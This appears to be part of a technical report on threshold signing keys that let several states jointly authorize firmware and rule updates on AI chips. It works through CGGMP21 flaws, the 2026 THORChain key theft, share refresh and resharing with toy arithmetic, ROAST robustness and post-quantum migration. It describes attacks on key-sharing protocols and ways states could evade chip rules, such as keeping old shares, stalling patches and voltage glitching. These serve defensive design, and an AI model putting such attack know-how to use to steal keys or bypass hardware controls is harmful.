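CGGMP21 does require the proof that GG18 and GG20 lacked. However, in November 2025, *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* (Varlakov, 2025) disclosed that the CGGMP21 paper left out one step in verifying that proof. The paper's security proof assumed that participants performed the step, but its instructions didn't include it, so neither did the code that Varlakov's company, Dfns, had written from them. A single malicious signer could rebuild the whole key, and INCIBE lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. The revised paper, CGGMP24, includes the step. Dfns added it to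 its library, along with other checks that the paper doesn't require, in case the proofs rest on further unstated assumptions.

Varlakov also described a forgery that is possible when holders prepare most of a signature in advance and later sign a bare hash they are given. An attacker who knows the public part of the prepared signature can choose a hash whose signature converts into a signature on a different message. Groth and Shoup had analyzed this weakness in *On the security of ECDSA with additive key derivation and presignatures* (2021) and proposed randomizing each prepared signature again before use, a step they consider very lightweight. Varlakov argues that this would create a new protocol, so the latest Dfns library instead blocks the use of prepared signatures with bare hashes. States could avoid the problem by not preparing signatures in advance and by having each device hash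 the update file itself.

### The theft of May 2026

On 15 May 2026, a thief took about $10.7 million from one of THORChain's five vaults. According to THORChain, the thief had joined two days earlier as an ordinary validator, one of the operators that jointly sign the network's transactions.

THORChain was running an old copy of tss-lib with three weaknesses. It accepted malformed Paillier keys, as in BitForge. One range proof did not verify that the number a participant encrypted was the same number the proof was about. In another proof, the random number meant to hide a secret was too small. THORChain had reviewed the code in late 2025 and concluded that the published BitForge and TSSHOCK attacks didn't apply to it. The first weakness alone would have taken millions of attempts to exploit, but the three together leaked secrets reliably.

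The thief made 864 signing attempts fail over two and a half days, gathering a little information from each, and then signed alone with the complete key. Binance had fixed two of the weaknesses in August 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain hadn't adopted the fixes, partly because it was preparing to replace GG20 with a version of DKLs that could also identify participants who cause failures. It has since patched the old code and still plans to replace it.

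A treaty group would be more likely than THORChain to notice an attack like this, since 864 failures in three days would stand out among five states that sign quarterly. But THORChain estimates that extracting one validator's share took only about 16 sessions, and in a 5-of-5 group the attacker would interact with all four other states in each session. A state could spread a few dozen failures over several years and blame them on bad connections. THORChain needed two cryptographers, working around the clock with the best available AI models, to reproduce the theft, and a major state's intelligence service could easily assign more.

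### Bad libraries or a bad idea

After the theft, some specialists argued that nobody should use threshold ECDSA for anything valuable. The wallet-security expert Taylor Monahan, quoted in *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026), said it "shouldn't be used in prod". Peterson, however, blames a particular generation of protocols. He cites a list by Arik Galansky, one of the BitForge researchers, of schemes and libraries that operators should retire. The list includes GG18, GG20, Lindell17, early versions of DKLs and several abandoned libraries.

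The history gives this narrower view some support. Golden Shoe, the wraparound bug, the dollar-sign flaw and the THORChain theft all involved tss-lib or copies of it, so the record contains fewer independent failures than its length suggests. Newer designs also remove some of the places where errors occurred. DKLs doesn't use Paillier keys. Two designs presented to NIST in 2026, TECLA and Octopus, use a different kind of encryption whose numbers can wrap at the same point as ECDSA's, which removes the mismatch that makes many of the range proofs necessary. NIST's list also includes Trout++, Twig and KU, which Dfns now uses by default. The Twig and KU teams report patents or pending patents, which could complicate use by several governments. These designs are too recent for the absence of known attacks to be strong evidence of their security.

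The case against the whole approach is that fixes have repeatedly turned out to need fixing themselves. TSSHOCK broke the proof that fixed Golden Shoe, and the flaw disclosed in 2025 was in the kind of proof that fixed BitForge. Peterson rated a CGGMP21 library as safe, with no known issues, six months after Varlakov's disclosure. A third family of protocols, which relies on an honest majority, has also had problems. In February, Trail of Bits (2026) reviewed one of these protocols for the company NEAR One and found two ways to extract the key by showing participants different information. According to zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org*, practitioners at a 2025 workshop agreed that the same implementation mistakes kept recurring.

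Threshold Schnorr schemes have had flaws too. The first version of FROST allowed forgeries, and Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) reports a key-generation flaw in libraries for FROST, GG18 and GG20. A participant could secretly use a polynomial of higher degree, which raised the signing threshold k and could leave the group unable to produce valid signatures, but did not reveal the key. THORChain's Solana vaults, which use a Schnorr-type signature, were not exposed to the 2026 attack. FROST needs neither Paillier keys nor range proofs because it never multiplies two secrets.

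Competent teams, auditors and even the protocols' designers have missed fatal errors in threshold ECDSA for years, although this doesn't show that dividing an ECDSA key safely is impossible. Such errors matter more for chips than for wallets. After a flaw comes to light, Verichains advises users to create new keys and move their money, because a patch doesn't help if someone has already copied the key. States can't switch to a new key on chips that have the old one fused into them. If researchers found a flaw in 2030, the states might never learn whether one of them had used it in 2027.

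A list of separate signatures avoids this risk even with ECDSA, because each state signs alone with ordinary, well-tested code. If a chip's boot code can check only one signature, the states could use a joint ECDSA key to approve a small second-stage program that counts separate signatures. They would then need the joint key only to replace that program, so an attacker would have far fewer signing sessions to exploit. However, anyone who extracted the joint key could still replace the program and bypass the count.

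## Renewing key shares and changing who holds them

A joint key fused into AI chips has to stay secret for as long as the chips run, which gives a thief years to collect k shares. The thief might copy state A's share in 2028 with the help of a corrupt technician, B's in 2030 and C's in 2033. If the key is 3-of-5, the thief learns nothing about it from the first two shares but can reconstruct it with the third.

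*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) described this kind of attacker, now called a mobile adversary. In the paper's model, infections move through a network like a virus or a worm. The defenders detect infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones, so only a fraction are infected at any moment, but over time the attacker may reach every machine.

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed a defense in which the holders regularly replace all their shares with new ones for the same key and erase the old ones. A thief must then break into k holders between one refresh and the next. If the key must stay secret for five years, a weekly refresh cuts the thief's time from five years to one week.

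### Adding a line through zero

The toy key 7 lies on the line 7 + 3x, which gives A, B and C the shares 10, 2 and 5. Adding 4x turns the line into 7 + 7x and the shares into 3, 10 and 6. The value at x = 0 is still 7, so the joint public key is still 13 and the chips need no change.

Anyone who knew the 4 could convert old shares into new ones, so no single holder should choose it. Instead, each holder picks a random line through zero and privately sends each of the others their point on it.

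| | Line | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from A | x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Update from B | 5x | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Update from C | 9x | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 4x | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Old share | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| New share | 7 + 7x | 3 | 10 | 6 |

A thief who has A's old share and C's new one gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which is 1 on the eleven-hour clock instead of the key, 7. The two shares are points on different lines, so together they are consistent with every possible key. A's and C's new shares give 7 × 3 + 5 × 6 = 51, which is 7.

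The holders check the updates much as they check shares during key generation. Each publishes a commitment to its slope but none to a constant term, so updates pass only if they come from a line through zero. B's commitment is 9, and C calculates 9^3 = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. This matches the public value of the update C received, 4. If B tried to change the key by using 2 + 5x, C would receive 6, whose public value is 18 instead of 16, and reject it. With five holders, a refresh takes 20 private updates, plus a set of commitments and a signed acceptance from each holder.

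An attacker who is inside A's machine during the refresh sees both A's old share and its new one. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count that machine as compromised in the periods before and after the refresh.

Recorded encrypted traffic is a less obvious danger. Suppose a thief records all the messages, steals A's old share and decryption key before the refresh, and steals C's new share and decryption key a year later. If neither state has changed its decryption key, the thief can read the 5 and the 9 sent to A and the 3 that A sent to C. A's line passes through zero and reaches 3 at x = 3, so its slope is 1. The slopes 1, 5 and 9 add up to 4 modulo 11. The thief adds 4 to A's old share to get A's new share, 3, and combines it with C's new share, 6, to recover the signing key.

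The holders therefore have to replace their communication keys too. In Herzberg and colleagues' protocol, each holder signs its new public key with its old private key before the shares change. A thief with the old private key could sign a false replacement, but the real holder would also announce its own new key, and two validly signed announcements from the same holder would prove that someone had stolen its old key.

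Similar arithmetic can restore a lost share. Suppose B loses its share, 10. A and C each pick a random line that is zero at B's point, x = 2, and here the two lines add up to 5(x − 2). A and C each add the combined line's value at their own point to their share, so A sends 3 + 6 = 9 to B, and C sends 6 + 5 = 11 → 0. B's point is midway between theirs, so B averages the two numbers and gets 9 × 6 = 54 → 10. B recovers its share without learning A's or C's. Recovery requires k surviving shares, so three states could restore a lost share of a 3-of-5 key, but four states couldn't restore one of a 5-of-5 key.

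### Switching from old shares to new ones

If one holder signs with an old share while the others use new ones, the signature is invalid, so the group has to agree on when to switch. *Pivot* (2026) describes a share refresh for servers that jointly compute a secret function, and its switching procedure would also work for signing keys.

1. One holder proposes a record of the new commitments.
2. Each holder checks the record against its own calculations and signs it.
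3. Once k holders have signed, each holder signs a second statement committing to the switch.
4. Once k holders have committed, they start using the new shares and erase the old ones.

The old shares keep working until the fourth step. Every request identifies the record it belongs to, so holders reject a session that would mix old and new shares.

*Pivot* assumes a broadcast channel on which everyone receives the same messages. Without one, k signatures don't prove that everyone received the same updates. In a 3-of-5 group, C could send one set of updates to A and B and another to D and E, then sign both records. Each pair would count three signatures, switch to its new shares, and erase its old ones. A and B would then hold only two matching shares, as would D and E, so no group could sign without C. Waiting for every member's signature, as ChillDKG does, would prevent this.

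A refresh that only some holders complete can destroy the key. In the wallet software affected by the Forget and Forgive attack, some holders overwrote their old shares while others kept theirs. Aumasson and Shlomovits (2020), in *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures*, add that in some cases an attacker could cause this split by corrupting selected network messages, without controlling any holder.

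A safer rule is for each state to store the new share beside the old one, which it erases only after all n holders have confirmed that they have their new shares. If a confirmation gets lost, some states keep both shares for longer, but the key remains usable. However, a state can withhold its confirmation and so prevent the others from erasing their old shares, which a thief might still steal.

Refreshing a share kept on an offline device takes about three trips to the vault: to produce the updates, to check the others' updates and store the new share, and to erase the old share. A state that misses the refresh has a useless share until the others help it catch up. *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices* (Kondi, Magri and colleagues) presents a refresh for 2-of-n wallets that the online holders run and the rest catch up with later.

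### Passing the key to new holders

Resharing moves the key to a different group, a different threshold, or both. Suppose A and C want to turn the refreshed 2-of-3 key into a 3-of-5 key. A multiplies its weight by its share, 7 × 3 = 21 → 10, and C does the same, 5 × 6 = 30 → 8. The two results add up to the key, 10 + 8 = 18 → 7. A and C then each share their result among the five new holders, using a parabola because the new threshold is three.

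| | Parabola | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 10 + x + 2x² | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| From C | 8 + 4x + 3x² | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| New share | 7 + 5x + 5x² | 6 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

The first three new holders have the weights 3, 8 and 1, and 3 × 6 + 8 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 51, which again reduces to 7. The new holders can also check that A shared the right number by raising the public value of A's old share, 8, to the power 7. The remainder is 12, which must match A's commitment to its constant term of 10.

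B was not needed here, because only k old holders have to take part, but all the new holders have to receive their shares.

Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia published this approach in 1997. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues point out in *Long Live The Honey Badger* that the 1997 version protects only against attackers that watch without interfering. A later version added checks but required all the new holders to be honest.

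Handing over a key also gives an attacker two groups to compromise, the old holders and the new ones. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example with a 3-of-5 key in which an attacker controls two members of each group, including one who belongs to both. If the old holders simply gave each newcomer another point on the existing curve, the attacker would have three points, enough to recover the key.

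*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) raises the number of shares needed from k to 2k − 1 during the handoff. An attacker with k − 1 shares from each of the old and new groups has at most 2k − 2, one too few. The holders then refresh the key shares and return the threshold to k.

| Protocol | Can change holders | Attacker it withstands | Growth in total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg and colleagues | No | Controls fewer than half | n³ |
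| Desmedt and Jajodia | Yes | Watches only | n² |
| CHURP | Yes | Controls fewer than half | n², or n³ after a fault |
| Yurek and colleagues | Yes | Controls less than a third and can delay messages | n³ |

In tests with 100 machines in North America, Europe and Asia, a CHURP handoff took 4.54 seconds, not counting the time to write to a real blockchain. The machines exchanged about 2.3 megabytes, compared with 5.3 gigabytes for the previous leading protocol. By the same formula, five states would exchange about 7 kilobytes. CHURP's fast version can detect a fault but can't always identify who caused it, so the group has to switch to a slower version when a fault occurs. The blockchain network Oasis bases its handoff on CHURP. Its design document, *Keymanager Secret Sharing*, leaves identifying the source of bad shares as a possible later addition because of the computation involved.

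Yurek and colleagues designed their protocols for networks that don't guarantee when messages will arrive. In groups of four, a laptop took about 0.01 seconds of computation to receive a share and pass it on. A version that allows higher thresholds took about 3 seconds, which would still be too short to matter to states.

The harder restriction for states is that these protocols guarantee a handoff will finish only if most holders are honest (third column of the table). States using a 5-of-5 key can't assume that, because the key is supposed to protect one honest state against four dishonest ones. The five states can still reshare the key if they all cooperate, but any one of them can stop the process.

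Resharing is also riskier than creating a key, because chips already depend on the key being reshared. Trail of Bits warn that the polynomial flaw they found in key generation could make an existing key permanently unusable in most resharing schemes based on Feldman's method. A new group of five might then need six shares to sign, and not notice until it had erased the old ones. Each recipient can prevent this by checking that there are exactly k commitments, one for each coefficient of a polynomial of degree k − 1.

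The League of Entropy, a group of organizations that jointly produces public random numbers, has changed its membership by resharing. But a threshold scheme may not include a resharing protocol. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires designers to discuss how their schemes could recover from a mobile adversary, but doesn't require them to provide a way to do so.

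### Old shares that still work

After a refresh, the old shares 10 and 5 still combine to 7. The chip checks signatures against the same public key as before, so it will accept signatures made with the old shares. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who reshare a 2-of-3 key to replace Eve with Carol. Eve's old share remains valid, so if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can sign together.

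Herzberg and colleagues considered honest machines under attack, whose owners want old shares erased. A state in a treaty might prefer to keep a copy of its old share, since it could be useful if the agreement broke down and copying it leaves no trace.

Refreshing therefore protects states from outside thieves much better than from one another. A set of old shares becomes useless once n − k + 1 holders have erased theirs, because fewer than k remain. For a 5-of-5 key, one erasure is enough, so any state can ensure this by erasing its own share. For a 3-of-5 key, three states must erase their shares, so each state has to trust at least two others to do so.

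The danger grows as states leave. If three of the original five members of a 3-of-5 group leave over ten years and keep their first shares, they can sign without any current member, and no later resharing can stop them. Raising the threshold from three to four does not solve this, since any three states with old shares can still sign.

The states could try to make erasure verifiable by keeping each share in a security module that never releases it and that signs a statement after erasing an old share. Petrie and Aarne describe trusted execution environments, which use a hardware root of trust to produce hard-to-fake evidence of what a machine is running. But a state that built its own module could make it sign a false statement, and a state that bought one could attack it physically. Petrie and Aarne mention attackers who disturb a device's voltage at the exact moment it checks its firmware's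 signature, so that it accepts unauthorized code. A module also can't prove that a backup stored elsewhere was erased. The states would therefore have to give up backups and rely on one another to restore lost shares, which is impossible with a 5-of-5 key.

Secure erasure is difficult to ensure in practice, so Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) investigated whether proactive sharing could work without it. It can't on ordinary computers, because any k shares from the same period determine the key, whatever the holders do afterwards.

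### Moving a chip to a new key

If enough holders may have kept old shares, the chips have to stop accepting the old key. In the flexHEG proposal, an update can change the rules for accepting later updates, so it could replace the joint public key.

Suppose a chip is running version 43. The states create a new key with a DKG and put its public key into version 44, which they sign with the old key. The chip checks the signature, stores the new public key, and raises its minimum version number so it can't return to version 43. From then on, it accepts only signatures made with the new key.

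Version 44 also needs a signature from the new key, because the chip checks its firmware again every time it starts. The chip requires both signatures before it switches keys, which also confirms that the new holders can sign. Without this check, a failed DKG could leave every updated chip with a key that nobody can use.

The hardware has to allow the key to be replaced. A chip can't overwrite a key burned into fuses, but its designers could include spare fuses for later keys and others that permanently revoke earlier ones. The number of spares limits how often the states can replace the key. Using the fused key to sign its successor would save fuses but wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone with k old shares could sign a different successor.

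The old key has to sign its replacement because the chip has no other way to verify the states' decision. If the chip accepted a new key without that signature, an owner could install its own key. A separate recovery key would work, but its holders could take over the chip, so the states would have to guard it at least as carefully.

If fewer than k shares survive and there is no recovery key, nobody can move the chips to a new key. A thief with k shares can also sign a replacement key, and each chip will follow whichever validly signed replacement it receives first. States should therefore replace a key as soon as they begin to doubt it, without waiting for proof of theft.

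Even a successful replacement affects only the chips that install the update. If three states kept their old shares of a 3-of-5 extension key, one of them could refuse the update in its own data centers, and the three could keep extending the old ruleset there.

A list of separate signatures has the same weakness on chips that don't update, but replacing keys is simpler. Each state generates a new key pair on its own, and the next quarterly update carries the five new public keys. Once a chip installs that update, the old private keys are useless on it, even if nobody erased them. With a shared key, states that don't trust one another to erase shares would have to run a new DKG and update every chip whenever a member leaves. They would then lose most of the benefit of changing holders without changing the chip.

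## What happens when a party stalls or sends bad data

Key generation, signing and resharing all need several parties to send correct messages, and one silent or faulty party can spoil a session. How much damage this does depends on what the other parties can do next.

Suppose A, B and C try to sign an update with a 3-of-5 key, but C sends a wrong number, so their contributions don't add up to a valid signature. In a protocol with plain abort, A and B learn only that the session failed, so they might pick C again and fail again. With identifiable abort, they also learn that C sent the bad number and can start over with D. A robust protocol produces a signature despite C's bad number, as long as enough honest holders are willing to sign.

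### How many can cheat and how many can be absent

Nobody can forge a signature while at most k − 1 holders are corrupt, and the group can still sign while at most n − k are absent. These limits add up to n − 1, so each increase of one in k lets the group tolerate one more corrupt holder but one fewer absent holder.

Suppose each of seven holders is reachable 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all seven are reachable is 0.95^7 = 0.698. The probability that exactly six are reachable is 7 × 0.05 × 0.95^6 = 0.257, and the probability that exactly five are is 21 × 0.05² × 0.95^5 = 0.041. So at least five are reachable on 99.6 percent of attempts.

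| Rule | Corrupt holders who still can't forge | Absences that still allow signing | Enough holders reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 1 | 97.7% |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 0 | 77.4% |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 | 99.98% |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | 99.6% |
| 7-of-7 | 6 | 0 | 69.8% |

*Real Threshold ECDSA* (Wong, Ma and colleagues) uses a stricter definition of robustness, under which any k − 1 corrupt holders must also be unable to stop the others from signing. This requires n to be at least 2k − 1. A 3-of-5 or 4-of-7 key meets that condition. A 5-of-7 key doesn't, because three corrupt holders can block a signature, even though it takes five to forge one.

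The percentages hold only if absences are unrelated, which is a reasonable assumption for power cuts but not for refusals by rival states. Allies may refuse together, and are most likely to when an update matters most. If a dispute led three allied states to boycott signing in 2 percent of quarters, a 5-of-7 group would fail about 2.4 percent of the time instead of 0.4 percent. After a power cut, signing usually succeeds the next day, but a boycott can last as long as the dispute.

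Absences are more disruptive in FROST because the coordinator has to choose the signers before they finish. Once it has chosen five of the seven, all five must reply. If each has a 5 percent chance of dropping out between the rounds, the session succeeds only 77 percent of the time, even though two other holders are available.

### Finding a bad signature share

In the toy FROST session, holders 1 and 3 sent the signature shares 1 and 5. Suppose holder 3 sends 6 instead. The total is now 7, whose public value is 13, but a valid signature needs 18. The coordinator then checks each share separately, using the public values of that holder's nonce and key share. The share's own public value must equal

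public nonce × (public key share)^(weight × challenge).

For holder 1, the right side is 8 × 12^(7 × 5). The exponent 35 reduces to 2 mod 11, and 8 × 12^2 reduces to 2 mod 23, which matches 2^1. For holder 3, the right side is 2 × 9^(5 × 5). The exponent 25 reduces to 3 mod 11, and 2 × 9^3 reduces to 9 mod 23. Holder 3's share is 6, and its public value, 2^6, reduces to 18 instead of 9, so the share is bad.

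Connolly and colleagues let the coordinator test the complete signature first and check individual shares only if that test fails, which saves work when everyone is honest. They state that FROST isn't robust. It also can't identify a participant that refuses to take part, a task they leave to the application. They suggest excluding misbehaving participants from later sessions, but a 5-of-5 group can't sign if it excludes anyone.

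The check convinces the coordinator, but other states need evidence that the bad share came from holder 3. An authenticated connection doesn't provide that evidence, because the coordinator could receive a 5 and report a 6. It could also send holder 3 one list of commitments and show everyone else another, and holder 3's honest share would then fail the check. To prevent both tricks, each holder could use a separate long-term key to sign its share together with the hash of the file and the list of commitments. Any state could then repeat the check.

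Even good evidence of a bad share doesn't prove bad intent. Wong and colleagues point out that an honest signer can look faulty because it runs an older version of the software or works from slightly outdated data.

### ROAST

One way to make FROST robust is to run a session for every possible group of k signers. A 5-of-7 key needs 21 sessions, which is manageable, but an 11-of-15 key needs 1,365. *ROAST* describes a protocol that runs far fewer.

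1. Each holder sends the coordinator commitments to one pair of nonces, and the coordinator adds it to a list of available holders.
2. As soon as the list has five names, the coordinator removes them and starts a FROST session with those five.
3. Each holder replies with its signature share and commitments to a new pair of nonces. If the share is valid, the coordinator puts the holder back on the list. If not, it ignores that holder from then on.
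4. The coordinator starts another session whenever five holders are available, and leaves the unfinished sessions open. It stops when any session has all five shares.

Suppose F and G want to block an update that A to E support. The first session consists of A, B, C, D and F, but F never replies. E and G are already on the list, so when A, B and C reply, the coordinator starts a second session with A, B, C, E and G. G never replies. Once D answers in the first session and A, B, C and E answer in the second, those five form a third session and complete the signature.

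A holder can't enter a new session until it has answered in its last one, so it can block only one session at a time. The n − k holders who might refuse can therefore block at most n − k sessions, and at least one of any n − k + 1 sessions must succeed. A 5-of-7 key needs at most three sessions to produce a signature.

The protocol is fast even when signers fail. Ruffing's conference talk *ROAST* reports tests of a 67-of-100 key with the coordinator in San Francisco and the signers in Frankfurt. Signing took 0.7 seconds when 33 signers crashed independently, and 7 seconds when the 33 worked together to spoil as many sessions as possible. In *ROAST in Rust*, Schacher (2024) tested a 5-of-7 key with two disruptive signers. Signing took an average of 2.05 sessions and 96 milliseconds with all machines in one region, and 2.48 sessions and 762 milliseconds with machines around the world. It never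 took more than three sessions.

A state that keeps its device offline in a vault would have to make a trip there for each response. In a 5-of-7 group, each state would need up to four trips, one for the first commitments and one for each of up to three signing sessions. If every honest state answered each request within three days, the signature would be ready within 12 days. Each device would need to store only one pair of nonces at a time.

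ROAST still depends on its coordinator, which can stop the process by doing nothing. Ruffing proposes that n − k + 1 holders each run ROAST as coordinator. At most n − k holders are faulty, so at least one coordinator is honest. With three coordinators, a 5-of-7 group might start nine sessions and produce several valid signatures on the same file, which is harmless if the chip accepts any of them. Each device would have sessions open with several coordinators at once, which is safe only because of FROST's binding factors.

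ROAST also assumes that the holders have already agreed on the file. *HARTS* (Bacho, Loss and colleagues, 2024) describes ROAST's form of robustness as weaker than that of some other schemes, and says ROAST doesn't guarantee a signature once a third or more of the holders are corrupt. Two corrupt holders out of seven are below that limit, but two out of five are above it.

### Other robust schemes and ECDSA

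Other Schnorr schemes build robustness into the signing protocol itself. The scheme by Gennaro and colleagues creates each nonce with a DKG, so the holders can rebuild a missing contribution. It tolerates a corrupt minority but needs messages to arrive by set deadlines. HARTS works without deadlines and is adaptively secure, but it requires that fewer than a third of the holders be corrupt. With HARTS, a group of five states could use a threshold of at most four.

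HARTS is designed to reduce traffic in large groups, which matters little to states. The Arctic scheme might suit them better, because its devices recompute their nonces in the second round and needn't store them between trips. But according to Schacher, making Arctic robust takes at least 3k − 2 participants, where k is the threshold, so a threshold of three requires at least seven.

Finding a cheater is harder in threshold ECDSA, because the holders multiply secrets together and a wrong result could come from any of several steps. Wong and colleagues compare two versions of the CGGMP protocol that can identify a cheater. One takes four rounds but needs identification data that grows with the square of the group size, while the other takes seven rounds and needs data that grows only in proportion to group size. A group of five states could easily handle either version.

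The greater drawback is that the holders have to abandon the session. To trace the fault, they reveal secret random numbers used to prepare the signature, and it isn't safe to continue with those numbers. Wong and colleagues' own protocol checks the contributions without revealing these numbers. It can drop a cheater and carry on if at least k honest signers remain, and it needs up to 30 percent less communication than earlier schemes when a fault occurs. ROAST isn't a ready alternative for ECDSA, since in 2024 Schacher knew of no scheme other than FROST that met ROAST's requirements.

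Identifying the party at fault also makes it harder to steal a key through repeated failed sessions, as the THORChain thief did, because a state that provably caused a failure can't keep blaming the network.

### Refusal or a cut cable

If D doesn't answer, the coordinator can't tell whether D is refusing, its machine has failed or someone has cut the cable. D could later produce a signed reply with an earlier date, but D chose that date itself, so it doesn't prove when the reply was sent. The coordinator might also have received the reply and discarded it.

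A deadline lets the others move on without settling what happened. They could also require every state to post its replies on a public log that they all copy. The log would stop the coordinator from hiding a reply, and it would show that D posted nothing before the deadline, though not whether D was able to post.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) studies this problem for consensus protocols, in which computers agree on a shared record. When the record stops growing, each computer blames those it hasn't heard from. Over many periods, the pattern of blame eventually exposes a culprit if more than half the computers are honest and the network delivers messages on time more than half the time. The paper proves that exposing a culprit is impossible if either condition fails.

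The result doesn't apply directly to signing, but it suggests that a treaty group could prove little. Five states that sign four times a year would have few periods to compare. A state that chose a 5-of-5 rule did so because it didn't want to rely on an honest majority, so it would be unlikely to accept a majority's verdict on who was silent.

States do have ways to communicate that computers in a network lack. A FROST signature share is 32 bytes long, so an ambassador could deliver it on paper or read it over the telephone as 64 hexadecimal characters. D might convincingly blame a cable fault for a day of silence, but not for a month of it. A treaty could also penalize absence whatever the cause. Ethereum does this with its "inactivity leaks", which gradually reduce the deposits of absent validators when the network stops finalizing its record.

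A state with a veto is entitled to use it, so many refusals would be open. In those cases, identifying the holdout adds no information, and the other parties have to negotiate.

### Letting each state sign alone

A list of separate signatures is robust without a special protocol. The update is complete when the fifth valid signature arrives, and nobody has to choose the five signers in advance. Each state makes one trip to the vault instead of up to four. If F and G never answer, the update is complete once the other five have signed.

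A list of signatures still tolerates at most n − k absences, and a missing signature is no better proof of refusal than a missing share. The list prevents failures in coordinating the signers, but it can't supply approval that a state withholds.

Under both designs, a late reply can authorize a ruleset that the other parties have dropped. Suppose four of five states sign a ruleset, the fifth, D, stays silent, and the others drop the proposal. With a list of signatures, D can add its own two months later and use the result in its own data centers. ROAST leaves sessions open, so D can do the same by completing the old session if it has obtained the other shares. The ruleset file therefore needs a date after which chips won't install it, as well as the date its rules expire.

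### When chips are waiting

A stall matters more when the current rules are about to expire. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration with five approvers, a single refusal keeps outdated rules in force, and three refusals make the chips lock or fall back to the baseline ruleset.

Fully locking down 100,000 chips for one week would mean losing 16.8 million chip-hours. A state that owns few AI chips would bear little of that loss, so it could demand concessions from states that own many in return for signing.

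The approvers can reduce the pressure by renewing early. If each ruleset lasts three months and they renew it every two, chips normally have at least a month left when signing begins. Even a 12-day ROAST run would leave more than two weeks to repair a machine or negotiate. However, a data center owner could use that extra month to delay installing stricter rules.

An urgent security patch allows no such margin. Suppose engineers find a flaw that lets an owner bypass the guarantee processor's rules. The patch changes the firmware, so all five states must approve it. They will want to examine it first, and comparing the patch with the old code will probably reveal the flaw. Any of the five could then exploit the flaw on its own chips while withholding its signature and claiming technical problems with its signing device. The others could extend the flawed version or let it expire, but they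 couldn't install the patch.

Better preparation would shorten unintentional delays. States could keep officials on call near the vaults, or use a list so that each official needs only one trip. Neither measure helps against a state that benefits from delay.

Lowering the threshold for patches to three would prevent one state from blocking them. But a firmware patch can change anything the firmware does, including how it enforces the rules, so any three states could change the agreed rules under the pretext of a patch. A narrower emergency power would let three states switch all chips to the baseline ruleset until everyone had approved the patch, but those three could restrict everyone else's chips by falsely claiming to have found a flaw.

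## Threshold signing that withstands quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a Schnorr, ECDSA or BLS private key from its public key, even if the private key were split into shares. An attacker who read the joint public key off a chip, 13 in the toy group, would get the private key, 7, without obtaining anyone's share. Refreshing the shares or raising k from three to five wouldn't help.

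Nobody has built such a computer. In *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that it did not know when one would exist and that experts disagreed significantly. Microsoft and other companies have since warned that one could appear within five years, according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026).

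The danger for chips comes from long-lived keys. If a factory fuses an elliptic-curve key into chips in 2027 and a state builds a quantum computer that can break the key in 2034, that state can forge updates for any of those chips that still trust it.

### Deadlines for the root of trust

NIST published its final migration plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October 2026. The plan deprecates elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Users may continue to use deprecated signatures at their own risk. The 2024 draft would have applied the 2030 date only to smaller keys, but the final version applies it to all approved sizes, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

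The NSA sets separate rules for US national security systems, which include most military and intelligence networks. Its list of permitted algorithms, CNSA 2.0, comes with deadlines that allow some exceptions.

| Date | What changes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New equipment must comply with CNSA 2.0 | National security systems |
| By 31 December 2030 | Owners must phase out equipment that can't support CNSA 2.0 | National security systems |
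| After 2030 | NIST deprecates elliptic-curve signatures | Systems that follow NIST standards |
| By 31 December 2031 | Quantum-resistant signatures become mandatory | National security systems and other high-priority federal systems |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows elliptic-curve signatures | Systems that follow NIST standards |

The NSA treats firmware signing as more urgent than other uses because manufacturers often can't change the signature-checking algorithm after a device ships. In March 2026, Stern's *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* asked suppliers to make all new hardware at least upgradeable to full quantum resistance, which it said would probably require a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust.

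A treaty wouldn't have to follow these rules, but manufacturers that sell to the US government will design their products to meet them. Based on Petrie and Aarne's estimates, elliptic-curve signatures would be deprecated, or nearly so, by the time flexHEG chips had replaced older chips.

A chip with a quantum-resistant key is still vulnerable to quantum attacks if it accepts updates signed with the old key alone. The chip has to require signatures from both keys or stop accepting the old key.

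### One-time keys in a tree

NSA prefers LMS and XMSS, two stateful hash-based signature schemes, for firmware because tested implementations are already commercially available. Their security relies only on the difficulty of reversing a hash function or finding collisions in it, and secure boot already depends on that difficulty.

Suppose a signer wants to sign a digit between 0 and 15. It picks a secret number and hashes it 15 times in a row, and the last result becomes the public key. To sign the digit 9, the signer reveals the result of the ninth hash. A chip hashes this value six more times and checks that the result matches the public key.

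Anyone who saw this signature could hash the value once more and get a valid signature on the digit 10. To prevent this, the signer uses a second chain to sign a check digit, which is 15 minus the first digit. For the digit 9, the check digit is 6. Changing 9 to 10 would change the check digit from 6 to 5, so a forger would have to reverse the hash function to get from the sixth hash back to the fifth.

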